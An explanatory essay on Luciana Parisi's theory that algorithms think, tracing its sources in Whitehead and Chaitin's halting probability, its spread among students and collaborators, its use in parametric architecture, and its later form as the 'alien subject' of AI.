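# The influence and criticism of Luciana Parisi's theory of algorithmic thought

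## What does Parisi mean by algorithmic thought?

Luciana Parisi is a philosopher of technology who writes about computation, design and power. According to Duke University's *Luciana Parisi*, they worked at Goldsmiths, University of London, from 2005 to 2019 and then moved to Duke, where they are a professor of literature. Parisi holds that algorithms think, but does not mean that software is conscious or that it reasons as people do.

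Parisi's main statement of the theory is *Contagious Architecture* (2013), a book about the algorithms that architects and interaction designers use. An architect may write rules, set some variables and let the software compute the form instead of drawing the finished shape. This raises the question of how much of the designing the software does. Parisi argues that computation is more than a mathematical tool and "constitutes a mode of thought in its own right". The publisher's description goes further and calls algorithms "thinking entities".

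Parisi rejects the ordinary view of an algorithm as a finite list of exact steps whose output is already implicit in those steps and the data. On that view, anything new comes from the programmer, the user or a fault. Parisi draws on two mathematicians, taking from Alfred North Whitehead a concept of thought that doesn't require a mind, and from Gregory Chaitin a proof that no program can compute certain precisely defined quantities.

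### Whitehead: thought without a mind

Whitehead was an English mathematician who took up a philosophy post at Harvard in 1924. His metaphysics replaces lasting things with brief events, which he called actual entities or actual occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred North Whitehead* quotes his description of them as "drops of experience, complex and interdependent". On this account, a stone and a person are both large networks of such events. Both consist entirely of experience, but experience in Whitehead's sense does not require consciousness, which is a late and rare development of it.

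An actual entity comes about in stages. It starts by taking in earlier entities that are already complete, which Whitehead called prehension. The *Contextual Index* to Whitehead's *Process and Reality* (1929) lists three factors in each prehension: the subject that prehends, the datum it prehends, and the "subjective form", which is how the subject prehends that datum. *Actual occasions* (2010) explains that the new entity also excludes the possibilities it does not realise, and that this exclusion is a negative prehension. The positive prehensions combine into a single new unity. Whitehead named the process concrescence, from the Latin for "growing together". Once the entity is complete, its own experience is over, but it persists as an object that later entities can prehend. Whitehead called the entity in this finished role a superject.

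Whitehead's distinction between physical and conceptual prehensions also matters for Parisi. A physical prehension takes in something actual, while a conceptual prehension takes in a possibility, a definite way things might be but perhaps are not. Whitehead called these possibilities eternal objects, and his examples include colours, patterns and numbers. Every actual entity, however small, has both a physical and a mental "pole", so every one prehends possibilities as well as actual things.

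Parisi and Stamatia Portanova apply this idea to software in *Soft thought (in architecture and choreography)* (2011). They point out that prehension is not limited to humans or even to living things. A stone prehends the water it falls into, and in a sum one number prehends another. An algorithm that works on data therefore prehends in the same sense. It registers some data, leaves other data out, and combines what it has registered into a result that the next operation can use. The physical side of this is the running of the hardware and software. The conceptual side, for Parisi and Portanova, is the handling of numbers as potentials, since a program constantly deals with values that nothing in the world has yet made actual. They conclude that computation is a kind of feeling, in Whitehead's technical sense of a positive prehension, and that a conceptual feeling of this sort is a thought.

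Their main example is *I've heard about…* (2005–6), a project by the architecture practice R&Sie(n) for a city without a plan. Its growth scripts take in the structural limits of what already stands, the natural light, the size of habitable cells, and even chemical data from the inhabitants' bodies. A robot called the VIAB, a little like a 3D printer, would secrete the city in a cement-like material. What it has built changes the data for what it builds next, and the sequence of instructions changes with the way the robot orders its data. An ordinary model represents an existing or intended city, but Parisi and Portanova say these scripts represent nothing. They borrow the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari's word "metamodel" for a formal system that constructs its own order. In their reading, the VIAB's thinking is the way it processes, rather than something it has, as a person has thoughts.

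### The halting problem and Omega

So far the argument shows at most that algorithms take things in and combine them. A critic could accept all of this and still object that the rules determine the outcome. Parisi answers this objection with the mathematical half of her theory.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple general-purpose computer and asked if there is a general method for determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Running a program gives the answer only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, we can't tell from that alone whether it will stop a minute later or run for ever. Turing proved that no general method exists, although many particular programs are easy to judge. Suppose a tester program always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite, looping for ever if the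 tester's output is "stops" and stopping if the output is "runs for ever". The tester would be wrong about this program, so no such tester can exist.

Chaitin turned this result into a number. Chaitin (2006), in *The Limits of Reason*, an article that Parisi cites, asks the reader to choose a program by flipping a coin, one flip for each binary digit, for as long as the computer goes on reading digits. Omega is the probability that a program chosen in this way will stop. A particular program *p* that is |*p*| digits long comes up with probability 2^(−|*p*|), since each flip has a one-in-two chance of matching. Adding up the programs that halt gives the definition:

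Ω = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), summed over all programs *p* that halt.

The definition requires that no valid program be the beginning of a longer valid program, as Calude and Chaitin explain in *What Is . . . a Halting Probability?* (2010). Without this rule, the same run of coin flips would count several times and the sum could grow without limit.

For example, suppose a toy machine has only three programs, 0, 10 and 110, and that 0 and 110 halt while 10 loops forever. Coin flips produce 0 with probability 1/2 and 110 with probability 1/8. They produce 10 with probability 1/4, but that program never halts, so it adds nothing to the sum. Flips that begin 111 match no program and also add nothing. Omega for this machine is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. In this example, the binary digits show which programs halt. The first and third digits are 1 because the one-digit and three-digit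 programs halt, and the second is 0 because the two-digit program does not.

The toy value was easy to find only because the behaviour of all three programs was given. A universal machine can run any program, so it has infinitely many of them, and nobody can list how they all behave. Its Omega can still be approximated from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and adding 2^(−|*p*|) each time a program *p* stops. The running total rises towards Omega and never passes it, but there is no general way to tell how far below Omega it still is.

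Someone who knew Omega's digits in advance could tell whether a program will ever stop. In the toy case, a person who knows the figure 0.625 can start all three programs and wait. Once 0 and 110 have stopped, the total is 0.625, so 10 will never stop, because it would raise the total to 0.875. The same reasoning works on a universal machine, where the first *N* digits of Omega are enough to determine whether each program up to *N* digits long stops. A program that could produce all of Omega's digits would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. So Omega is incomputable, even though it has an exact value once one has chosen a programming language.

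The property of Omega that Parisi uses most also comes from Chaitin, who shows that no program much shorter than *N* digits can compute its first *N* digits. Chaitin measures the information in a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it. The digits of pi, like Omega's, go on for ever without repeating, but a short program generates them, so pi contains little information in this sense. A million digits with no pattern, such as Omega's first million, need a program of about a million digits, because the program has to quote them. Calude and Chaitin print Omega's first forty digits for one choice of language, but any given program can compute only finitely many. They compare the rest to "an infinite stream of contingent, accidental yes/no facts", which is striking in pure mathematics, where every truth is supposed to be necessary.

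### The incomputable as a condition of computation

Parisi treats the incomputable as part of computation, whereas most people who learn about the halting problem take it to mark the limit of what computers can do. In a passage of *Contagious Architecture* reproduced on the blog This Cage Is Worms, Parisi writes that "incomputable algorithms" are not exceptional cases that mark "the moment at which programming breaks down", but "point toward a new conception of rule". The term "incomputable algorithms" is odd, since by definition no algorithm produces what is incomputable. Parisi seems to mean that ordinary rule-following always involves quantities that no shorter rule could produce.

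Parisi gives the idea a history in a 2015 essay, "Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable", in Pasquinelli's collection *Alleys of Your Mind*. In Parisi's account, Turing saw computation as stopping where the incomputable begins, and Chaitin moved this limit into the process itself. Parisi takes Chaitin to show that in every computation the output outgrows the input, so that processing adds data the instructions did not contain, and that this surplus can change what the rules were for. This extends Chaitin's own result, which concerns how short a program for Omega's digits can be. Parisi's claim of computational contingency, that computation can produce something new which its rules do not settle in advance, depends entirely on this extension.

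Parisi and Portanova include Omega in their list of what Whitehead calls eternal objects, alongside "two-ness" and the square root of minus two. If an algorithm conceptually prehends numbers as potentials, and these potentials include infinite patternless quantities, then the algorithm is related to something it can never fully process. Parisi and Portanova insist that this relation allows the algorithm to operate rather than interrupting it, because finite rules take shape only in relation to an infinity that they do not exhaust. They borrow the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's word "contemplation" for this relation, but shift the emphasis from bodily sensation to the mathematics of indeterminate quantities.

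Parisi uses Whitehead's account of novelty to answer the objection that rules fix everything in computation. Whitehead held that novelty arises when a pure possibility enters an event and makes the inherited material definite in a new way. Parisi argues that incomputable quantities enter computation in the same way, so each run of a program is an event in which something is decided.

### Soft thought

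Parisi and Portanova call all this soft thought, which they define as the "numerical and logical mode of thinking which is proper of software itself". The word "soft" refers to software, and the important word in the definition is "itself". The third chapter of *Contagious Architecture*, "Architectures of Thought", opens and closes with sections on the concept. The 2011 article shows the concept's purpose more clearly, because Parisi and Portanova wrote it against particular opponents in digital art and design.

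Some of these opponents were theorists and makers of glitch art. The sound designer Kim Cascone had written of an "aesthetics of failure", in which code becomes interesting when it goes wrong and a crash, skip or corrupted image produces something unplanned. This reflected a broader view of code as performance, in which code is what it does in the world and new things arise from its material execution, including its faults. Parisi and Portanova grant that code acts. They object that, on this view, a program that runs correctly isn't creative, and all novelty has to come from outside, through an accident or a physical effect. If the incomputable is already part of the logic, novelty doesn't require an accident.

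Another group looked for the value of digital art in the body of the person who experiences it. Parisi and Portanova associate this view with the media theorist Mark Hansen and with performances that use motion capture to make technology feel more fluid and organic. They argue that on this view, too, numbers matter only after they have been turned into colours, sounds or sensations, whereas they think quantities are already aesthetic. They use "aesthetic" in an unusual way, to refer to feeling in Whitehead's sense, so a computation can be aesthetic even when nobody sees or hears a result.

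The article's second example, the website *Synchronous Objects*, tests this on dance, a hard case because it is so bodily. The choreographer William Forsythe's company and Ohio State University recorded the piece *One Flat Thing, reproduced* and converted its cues and alignments into data, which they used to make diagrams, animations and milled objects. Parisi and Portanova treat the site as a piece of thinking in its own right rather than a tool for understanding the dance. For them, counterpoint is an eternal object, an indeterminate idea of accord that could take any number of forms. When the software marks two dancers as aligned, the idea becomes definite in one of those forms. They admit that the process loses most of the movement's living quality, but reply that an order emerges which a spectator in the theatre could easily miss.

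Parisi and Portanova also distinguish soft thought from two theories in cognitive science. The philosopher Andy Clark holds that the mind extends into notebooks and machines, which makes an algorithm one more part of a human cognitive system. They like the idea that thought can extend beyond the skull, but see no reason why everything outside it should follow one universal grammar of thinking. Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson tied cognition to a living body acting in its surroundings, and so denied that processing symbols amounts to thought. Parisi and Portanova object that Clark, Varela and Thompson all take an algorithm seriously only when it is attached to a body or another physical support.

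### Instrumental reason

The 2011 article closes by warning that soft thought is also a new opening for power, since capitalism can profit from the capacity of rules to take in new ideas. The 2015 essay develops this political side by criticizing a long-standing argument of the Frankfurt School, the group of German social theorists that included Max Horkheimer and Herbert Marcuse. They held that modern society had reduced reason to an instrument that finds efficient means without judging ends. The computer looks like a perfect example, since it calculates and follows instructions to reach goals set by its owner. Later critics of digital capitalism kept this basic picture, and many looked for a refuge from calculation in feeling, intuition or desire.

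Parisi begins with financial markets, where trading algorithms respond to one another in milliseconds while a person needs about a second to notice a danger and react. Parisi doubts that a theory that sees only mechanical obedience in algorithms can explain such a system. A common reply to critics who hold this theory is that software now learns from its surroundings and adapts. Parisi accepts this but thinks it helps the critics more than it harms them, because companies use adaptive systems to anticipate behaviour and profit from it. In those systems, change still comes from outside. The essay therefore depends on Chaitin's incomputable, which is supposed to be a source of change within calculation.

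If that is right, critics can no longer put calculation on one side and everything that escapes it on the other. Parisi finds the incalculable within calculation and concludes that the incomputable "cannot be simply understood as being opposed to reason". Reason now includes the processing of things it cannot fully know. The critique of instrumental reason must then change too, because it describes a machine with a fixed purpose and a predetermined result, and actual machines do not work that way. Parisi does not treat automation as inherently favouring anyone. They caution against "naïve enthusiasm" and say that the computation of infinity is central to the way capital exploits intelligence. They claim that neither capital nor its critics fully control what automated processing may become. Parisi calls this processing a "new alien mode of thought", a phrase that anticipates the "alien subject"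 of their 2019 work on AI.

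## How did "soft thought" spread through software studies, media theory and architecture?

Parisi developed soft thought while teaching at Goldsmiths, where several people who later worked on related ideas studied. Parisi ran the MA in Interactive Media, according to the jacket copy of *Contagious Architecture*, reposted on a blog as *luciana parisi contagious architecture* (2013). By February 2016, they were a Reader, chaired the Centre for Cultural Studies' PhD programme and co-ran the Digital Culture Unit, according to the Berliner Festspiele. In April 2019, they chaired a PhD programme in the Department of Media, Communication and Cultural Studies, according to the Haus der Kulturen der Welt.

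These posts gave Parisi an audience of students, but they don't show who took up the theory, because the chair of a programme does not supervise everyone in it and students often pursue their own ideas.

### Doctoral students

Conrad Moriarty-Cole took Parisi's master's module "Critical Theory: Interactive Media" and later became Parisi's doctoral student. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, *The Machinic Imaginary*, Moriarty-Cole (2023) calls Parisi's work "the initial inspiration" for it. Marina Vishmidt and the media theorist Matthew Fuller also supervised the thesis, and Fuller took over for the final stage.

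Moriarty-Cole starts from a claim credited to Parisi, that the development of computation has produced a more-than-human way of being in the world. The thesis connects this claim to the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who held that societies create the shared meanings through which their members think and act, and called this the social imaginary. Moriarty-Cole argues that machines now create and carry some of those meanings, and calls their part in this the "machinic imaginary".

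The argument relies on machine learning. A programmer gives a learning algorithm some data and a goal, which can be as loose as finding a pattern. The algorithm forms an abstract model as it relates its inputs to its outputs. Moriarty-Cole describes this model as a world, borrowing the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, which means the environment as it exists for a particular creature. The algorithm's world is mathematical rather than bodily, and Moriarty-Cole accepts that it may be even simpler than a tick's. It becomes complex enough to deserve philosophical attention once the algorithm interacts with people, for example by learning from their social media posts.

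Moriarty-Cole's thesis builds on Parisi's argument but attributes novelty mainly to learning and interaction, whereas Parisi looked for it inside calculation itself. For the claim that computation has a creative capacity of its own, the thesis cites M. Beatrice Fazi's 2018 book rather than Parisi. The resulting account is easier to connect to real machine-learning systems, which do form models from data, but it depends much less on Chaitin.

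Castoriadis hoped for a society that could reflect on its own institutions and deliberately remake them. Moriarty-Cole argues that a society can't fully reflect on itself if machines create some of its meanings in ways that people cannot understand. Moriarty-Cole calls this a new form of existential alienation and asks what kind of political practice is still possible under it.

Parisi supervised Ramon Amaro's thesis with Fuller, but soft thought is not among its keywords or the concepts in its abstract. The thesis, *Machine Learning, Sociogeny, and the Substance of Race* (2018), studies how machine learning sorts people into classes and how that sorting supports racial hierarchy. "Sociogeny" is the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon's term for how society produces what looks like an individual's psychic condition. Amaro also draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter and on Gilbert Simondon, a philosopher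 of technology.

One of Amaro's examples is Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of Google advertising, which found that searches for names associated with Black people often brought up advertisements suggesting a criminal record, even for people who had never been arrested. Amaro does not think the algorithm understands race, and worries that critics will blame it or its engineer and overlook the wider habit of counting and classifying people that produced the result. The same concern applies to any theory that treats algorithms as thinkers, since it could make the institutions behind them harder to see. Amaro does not reject machine learning, and ends by proposing to take it apart and rebuild it for Black self-making.

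Amaro, Parisi's student, may also have influenced her. Ezekiel Dixon-Román, one of Amaro's examiners, published a chapter with Parisi in 2020 that has "sociogenic prediction" in its title. Parisi's 2021 article on algorithmic thought uses both Wynter and Simondon. But Amaro, Parisi and Dixon-Román could each have come to Wynter and Simondon independently, so the overlap shows only that they shared interests.

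### Portanova and Fazi

Luciana Parisi and Stamatia Portanova first published the idea of soft thought together, in a 2011 article. The half of the article on dance tests the idea against two accounts of what software adds to human thinking.

The first account comes from the philosopher Alva Noë, who worked on the *Synchronous Objects* website. Noë compares the site to a weather bureau's model of a storm. The bureau models the storm to predict it, and the site models William Forsythe's dance to help people grasp a structure that is hard to follow on stage. Parisi and Portanova find this view of models too narrow, but they welcome Noë's remark that a good model has to be nearly as complex as the thing it models, so a person can get lost in it, as in a map, and may want to study it for its own sake. They take this as support for treating the site as more than an explanation of the dance.

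The geographer Nigel Thrift supplied the other account. He uses "qualculation" to mean the constant background of calculation in modern life, such as tracking and mapping systems. In his account, this background changes how people sense space and time. Parisi and Portanova accept the description but object that Thrift looks for what is new in people's perceptions, after the calculation has had its effect, while they want to find it in the calculation itself.

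They answer with Whitehead's distinction between real and pure potential. Real potential is the capacity of an existing thing to become material for something else, as when the site's makers turn a recorded movement into a diagram or a piece of furniture. Pure potential belongs to an eternal object, such as counterpoint, which isn't tied to any particular case. On their account, real potential explains how data passes from the dance to the diagram, and pure potential explains why the diagram is more than a copy.

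The example only partly supports Parisi and Portanova. Forsythe had already described the dance's cues as an internal clock of signals that the dancers give and receive, and the site's makers chose to map those cues. Parisi and Portanova reply that human decisions settle only the particular alignments and leave the idea of counterpoint itself open. But the example does not show that the software, rather than the choreographer, brought counterpoint into the work. The article attracted some early attention outside software studies. *Article* (2012), a post on the blog Bodies in Movement, recommended it that February but did not develop the concept of soft thought.

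Parisi's other main collaborator on algorithms in this period was Fazi. Their chapter "Do Algorithms Have Fun? On Completion, Indeterminacy and Autonomy in Computation" appeared in 2014 in *Fun and Software*, a collection that treats fun as part of the culture and aesthetics of computing, according to Duke University's list of Parisi's publications. If every event has some experience, as Whitehead held, the title's question is a serious one about what a computation's own activity amounts to, apart from any pleasure the programmer or user gets from it.

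Fazi took both an MA and a PhD at the Centre for Cultural Studies, where Parisi taught (Monoskop, *M. Beatrice Fazi*). The public record of the doctoral thesis, *The Aesthetics of Contingent Computation* (Fazi, 2015), doesn't name a supervisor, and Goldsmiths keeps the full text closed until July 2029. Parisi probably taught Fazi, but there is no confirmation that Parisi supervised the thesis. Fazi later developed a separate theory of contingency in computation and returned to it after the arrival of generative AI, as *Machines That Create* (Fazi, 2024) explains.

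### Software studies and media theory

Parisi and Portanova published "Soft Thought" in "A Billion Gadget Minds", the special issue that launched *Computational Culture*, a journal of software studies. This brought the concept to readers who already studied code as a cultural object. The journal also published a review of *Contagious Architecture* in 2014.

Media theorists published a section on the wider question, titled "Algorithmic Thought", in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2021. Fazi (2021), in *Introduction*, explains why the section avoids the usual phrase "artificial intelligence". Cognitive science generally treats cognition as computation over representations in the mind, and so assumes that minds resemble computers. Fazi wants the humanities to be able to study machine thinking without first accepting that resemblance. Fazi sees the lack of an agreed definition of "thought"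 as an advantage, because living beings and machines may need different descriptions of what they do. "Algorithmic" narrows the subject to general-purpose machines that carry out logical operations by well-defined rules.

This is very close to the subject of soft thought, but it is limited evidence of influence. Parisi wrote one of the section's three articles and Fazi, a former co-author, wrote another, so the section partly continues their own work. The third contributor, the German media theorist Wolfgang Ernst, is a better test of influence because he comes from a different tradition.

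Ernst accepts that it is worth asking whether algorithms think, but argues that if they do, it is only when a physical machine runs them, step by step and in time. Ernst coined "technológos" for this union of logic and material device. This view contradicts one of the main claims of soft thought by bringing back the physical support that Parisi and Portanova wanted to do without, though that support is the machine's hardware rather than a human body.

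Fazi's article in the section concerns deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks. Fazi argues that these systems form abstractions that have no common measure with human concepts, so explaining them to people resembles a failed translation. Like Parisi, Fazi holds that machine thinking is not a copy of human thinking, but Fazi's evidence is the difficulty people have in interpreting the systems, whereas the 2011 article relied on Omega and eternal objects.

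Parisi's position had also shifted by then. In 2011 Parisi and Portanova warned against seeing algorithms mainly as "doers", because algorithms also had a relation to pure potentials. In Fazi's summary of the 2021 article, Parisi describes algorithms as dynamic procedures and as acts that can intervene in orders of knowledge. The mathematical source is now ludics, the logician Jean-Yves Girard's approach to logic as an interaction between rules. Parisi uses it to ask whether algorithms might overturn racialised and gendered categories of thought. Interaction has a much larger role here than in soft thought, which brings Parisi closer to Moriarty-Cole's position.

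The artist Jon Meyer wrote one of the more detailed responses from outside this circle, in a doctoral thesis for the art department at Goldsmiths. John Chilver and Michael Newman supervised the thesis, and Meyer describes its reading of Whitehead as independent. *Art and peripheral digital activity* (Meyer, 2019) is about what digital systems do at the edge of people's awareness. One example is a Tinder user who asked the company for their personal data and received an 800-page document, much of it on behaviour they had not known the app was recording.

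Meyer lists *Contagious Architecture* among recent work on Whitehead and later discusses it in more detail. In Meyer's reading, Parisi recasts Whitehead's claims about reality as claims about computation. For example, Whitehead held that the world does not reduce to logical axioms, and Parisi makes incomputable limits intrinsic to computing. Meyer admires the project but says the mixture of vocabularies causes "double vision", because it is sometimes hard to tell whether a sentence is about the universe or computers.

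Meyer had another reason not to follow Parisi. Parisi stresses that computation is independent of people and looks for this independence in sophisticated software, while Meyer cares about how people encounter digital systems together. Very simple technology can have enormous effects in that setting. Meyer notes that the attackers in Paris in 2015 coordinated by text message on cheap phones, which required hardly any data and only the most basic messaging algorithms.

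Meyer's alternative, which also comes from Whitehead, compares an actual entity to a decision procedure, a way of getting from what is given to a definite outcome. Meyer argues that a digital function is a narrow, idealised case of this general process, and that to understand its effects one must put it back into its concrete circumstances. The main example, the work of the artist Tino Sehgal, involves no visible technology. Sehgal arranges live encounters between people, which Meyer reads as decision procedures. Meyer's thesis thus shows that one can take up Parisi's problem and apply Whitehead to the study of computing without using soft thought or the incomputable.

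### Parametric design

Parisi's examples were closer to the work of architects than to that of any other profession. In parametric design, an architect defines relationships between variables instead of fixing each dimension. A model of a façade might tie the width of the windows to the height of the floor and the angle of the sun. When the architect changes the floor height, the software recalculates the windows and everything that depends on them. Parametricism makes this linked variation the basis of an architectural style.

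Penn Libraries' table of contents for *Contagious Architecture* lists the part on parametricism within a chapter on "topological control". Topology is the study of properties that survive when a shape stretches or bends without tearing. It appeals to designers who want a surface to vary smoothly while remaining one surface. Parisi had been writing about it since at least 2012, when "Digital Design and Topological Control" was published. The concern is that smooth variation can be a kind of control. If every part adjusts to every other, a change in one place produces a response everywhere, but only within the relationships somebody has already built into the model.

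Parisi opposes this with mereotopology, which combines topology with the relation of parts to wholes. It lets them treat spaces as separate events that a continuous surface doesn't absorb. Parisi then uses the incomputable to argue that no set of parameters could capture everything at work in the computation. This is a philosophical claim about parametric models and would be hard to test by using one. A result may surprise an architect simply because the model has too many linked variables to follow, which requires nothing incomputable.

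Parisi and Portanova also complained that architects who wrote generative algorithms valued them mostly for the organic, flowing forms they produced. Soft thought puts the interest in the calculation, so a plain box could be as good an example as a curved tower. In the R&Sie(n) city project, *I've heard about…*, they singled out "protocols of incertitude", instructions that the architects deliberately left incomplete. They thought the city's code was open to quantities it could not compute, which is a stronger sense of "open" than open-source, since the results of a shared script can still be entirely settled.

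A later R&Sie(n) project, *Une architecture des humeurs*, shows in more detail how such a design might work. The account on the architects' site, New-Territories' *an architecture “des humeurs”*, begins with an interview. A future resident states their wishes while a collecting station registers chemical signals from their body, such as dopamine, adrenaline and melatonin. The architects were interested in cases where a person's body chemistry suggested something different from what they said, which they called *malentendus*, or misunderstandings.

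The team then turned the disagreements into spatial relationships, using set operations such as inclusion and intersection to work out whether one dwelling should attract, touch, ignore or repel another. The calculations assumed units of 12 by 12 by 12 metres. Once the units had formed clusters, the software looked for a structure to hold them up. The mathematician François Jouve wrote an algorithm that calculated the forces and shaped the supports at the same time, and repeated this until the units could support one another. Usually, an engineer sizes the structure after an architect has designed the building. A robot called Viab02 was to extrude the supports in a mixture of cement and bio-resin, without moulds.

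The project fits Parisi's picture of architecture well in that nobody draws the final form in advance, but less well in its source of novelty. The architects wanted unpredictability from human bodies and conflicts between desires, which lie outside the code. Jouve's algorithm searches for a structure that satisfies precise inputs, including loads and material properties, and nothing in that description depends on incomputable quantities. New-Territories names Antonin Artaud and Gilles Deleuze as direct influences, and traces the mathematics to work on shape derivatives that began with Jacques Hadamard.

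The theory also cannot have been a source for the project, because the exhibition opened in Paris on 22 January 2010, more than a year before "Soft Thought" appeared and three years before *Contagious Architecture*. The earlier project, *I've heard about…*, dates from 2005–6. The theory is a later interpretation of that kind of work. Neither project became a building. *Une architecture des humeurs* was a research exhibition of 600 square metres, and the Canadian Centre for Architecture's archive record, *une architecture des humeurs*, covers renderings, screenshots of 3D models, material research and physical models. The construction technique came from robotics. The architects had developed a similar material with Behrokh Khoshnevis's laboratory at the University of Southern California for *I've heard about…*.

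No built work or design method in this record goes back to soft thought, but Parisi did take part in architectural discussion. In 2020 they contributed a chapter, "The Intelligence of Computational Design", to a book whose 14 contributors included architects, designers and programmers. The invitation is evidence that people in the field wanted to hear from Parisi, but not that architectural theory has built on soft thought, which would require using the concept to explain or change a design.

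## How did the "alien subject" enter the philosophy of AI?

In 2015 Parisi called automated processing an alien mode of thought. Parisi then developed the phrase into a thesis about artificial intelligence in "The Alien Subject of AI", published in the journal *Subjectivity* in March 2019. Duke University's list of Parisi's articles includes two companion pieces published within two months of it. One of them, "Xeno-Patterning", asks whether machine thinking can still contain anything alien if planetary automation has already settled what the future will look like.

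### The machine as servant

The 2019 article begins with a common fear about automation. Software now scores and ranks people and predicts their behaviour, using statistical correlations to make decisions that once required judgement. Philosophers since Kant have described the human subject as someone who can reason independently and set their own ends. If mindless procedures make the decisions, that subject seems to disappear.

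Parisi thinks the fear depends on a "servo-mechanic" picture of machines. The term comes from the servomechanism, a device such as power steering that corrects its own movement to carry out a command. In this picture, people either use the machine for their own purposes or get caught in its blind routines, and the machine doesn't think in either case. Critics often say that there is no human subject apart from technology. Parisi reverses this and asks whether there can be technology without a subject.

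Parisi examines two political responses to automation and finds the same picture of the subject in both. The first is refusal. The French collective Tiqqun, in "The Cybernetic Hypothesis" (2001), described cybernetics, the science of control through feedback, as a way of governing people by tracking and steering their responses. Tiqqun proposed becoming opaque to the system. Parisi's example of this tactic is CV Dazzle, a project by the artist Adam Harvey that uses hair and make-up to stop face-recognition software from finding a face. Parisi objects that machines will learn to recognise what escapes them now, and that a person who hopes to step outside the network still imagines the old self-determining subject, who thinks and acts independently of any instrument.

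Accelerationists would rather take over the machines. The Italian philosopher Antonio Negri, whom Parisi discusses alongside them, wants to use computing power to shorten working hours, raise wages and pay everyone a social income. Parisi has more sympathy for this view but thinks it still treats the machine as a servant, only with a new master. The machine is also shaped by the history of its design and data, so imposing a better purpose on it may not change how it works.

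Parisi doesn't want to rescue the rational, self-determining subject of European thought, partly because of the philosopher Denise Ferreira da Silva's argument that European thought defined this subject in contrast to people it classed as racially different. If Ferreira da Silva is right, a critic of AI who simply mourns this subject is also defending the racial hierarchy that came with it.

### From soft thought to machine reasoning

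Parisi's own proposal, the "alien hypothesis", draws on a dispute about mathematical truth. On the usual view, a statement is true or false whether or not anyone can prove it. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer held that a mathematical statement becomes true only when someone constructs a proof. For example, on the usual view, the question of whether a hundred sevens in a row occur somewhere in the digits of pi already has an answer, though we may never learn it. For Brouwer, it has no answer until someone finds the sevens or proves that they can't occur. Truth then depends on a process that takes time, and Parisi sees an affinity with Turing's halting problem, where no general method can determine in advance whether a program will halt.

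Parisi combines this with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of abduction, the step in which a reasoner guesses at an explanation. In Parisi's version, the reasoner starts with a hypothesis, collects data and then works out a rule. A doctor who sees an unfamiliar rash might guess at its cause, order tests and only then settle on a rule for similar patients. Parisi thinks some learning systems reason like this when information is missing, as in medical diagnosis or the prediction of financial risk, while others only amplify existing prejudices. In systems that reason this way, rules result from the reasoning and remain open to revision.

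Parisi admits that it is too early to conclude that machines are subjects able to know and change their own rules, and describes the inquiry as partly fictional. The alien subject is therefore a possibility Parisi sees in machine reasoning, not a claim that any existing AI has a self. Parisi also does not show a rule emerging from a particular learning system in the way Peirce describes, so the connection between Brouwer's mathematics and machine learning remains an analogy.

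The theory had changed considerably since soft thought. Soft thought covered any algorithm that processes data, including a fixed script that never learns, because Whitehead's concept of prehension was broad enough to include it. The 2019 version uses little of Whitehead and depends mainly on learning. Thinking now means forming and revising hypotheses, which is closer to what most people mean by the word. Parisi still treats Chaitin's incomputable as a condition of computation. But Parisi's opponents are now political theorists, whereas in 2011 they were mainly theorists of digital art, and the question of who counts as a subject has become central.

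### Recursive colonialism

Parisi developed the political side of the argument with Ezekiel Dixon-Román, a scholar of quantification then at the University of Pennsylvania. Their *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation* (2020) starts from recursion, in which a system feeds its outputs back in as inputs or a procedure calls itself. They argue that colonialism is also recursive, because it survives by adapting to each disturbance and rebuilding its hierarchies in a new form, now with the help of computation.

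In predictive policing, for example, a force that sends more patrols to the districts where a model predicts crime will record more offences there, and the next model will learn from those records. Parisi and Dixon-Román describe the general process using Sylvia Wynter's version of sociogeny, in which societies write their racial categories into people's bodies. They extend this to data and algorithms, which can also absorb a social hierarchy and make it look natural.

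Their claim about programming itself is harder to defend. Programmers use "divide and conquer" for a method that breaks a problem into smaller versions of itself, and Parisi and Dixon-Román say that this colonial language is "not random nor by happenstance". But a program can add up a column of figures by splitting it in two, adding each half in the same way and combining the totals, without ranking one half above the other. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that programming shares a logic with colonial rule. The policing example supports their position better, because there the old hierarchy affects the new result through the data.

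The collaboration also complicates the role of the incomputable, which in 2019 was mainly what opened computation to something new. Parisi and Dixon-Román now say that a recursive system can respond to each limit by adding another rule, and so use its own incompleteness to keep going. Their alternative is "cosmo-computation", which adapts the philosopher Yuk Hui's idea of cosmotechnics. Hui holds that every technology belongs to a particular culture's understanding of the cosmos, so there is no single universal technology. Parisi and Dixon-Román want computation to become plural in the same way. They look to ludics, the logic of interaction that Parisi also used in 2021, but do not describe a program that would count as cosmo-computation.

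Parisi and Dixon-Román belong to the Critical Computation Bureau, a research collective whose other members are Tiziana Terranova, Oana Pârvan and Brian D'Aquino. According to e-flux (2021), the Bureau held a two-week online symposium with more than twenty speakers in December 2020 and edited issue 123 of *e-flux journal* a year later. The issue applied recursive colonialism to several new areas, including refugee humanitarianism and Black music. *Technology, Postcoloniality, and the Mediterranean*, by Terranova and Iain Chambers, also published by e-flux, applies it to the Mediterranean, which it describes as a laboratory for technologies that control migration. The article uses the concept to explain something Parisi had not, but Terranova belongs to the Bureau, so it is not an independent use of the concept.

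Parisi contributed two dialogues to the issue, one with Steve Goodman about the golem myth and Black music, and one with Ferreira da Silva. The second, *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics* (Parisi and Ferreira da Silva, 2021), traces the servant picture further back. Parisi cites Louis Chude-Sokei's research on nineteenth-century writers who compared enslaved Black people with automata, assuming that both could carry out tasks but could not originate ideas without a human mind to direct them. She finds the same assumption in present-day descriptions of AI as a tyrannical master or a failed human. Parisi and Ferreira da Silva argue that "automated reasoning of an alien kind" could break with this assumption, though Ferreira da Silva cautions that the old oppositions of modern thought can return inside a theory meant to leave them behind.

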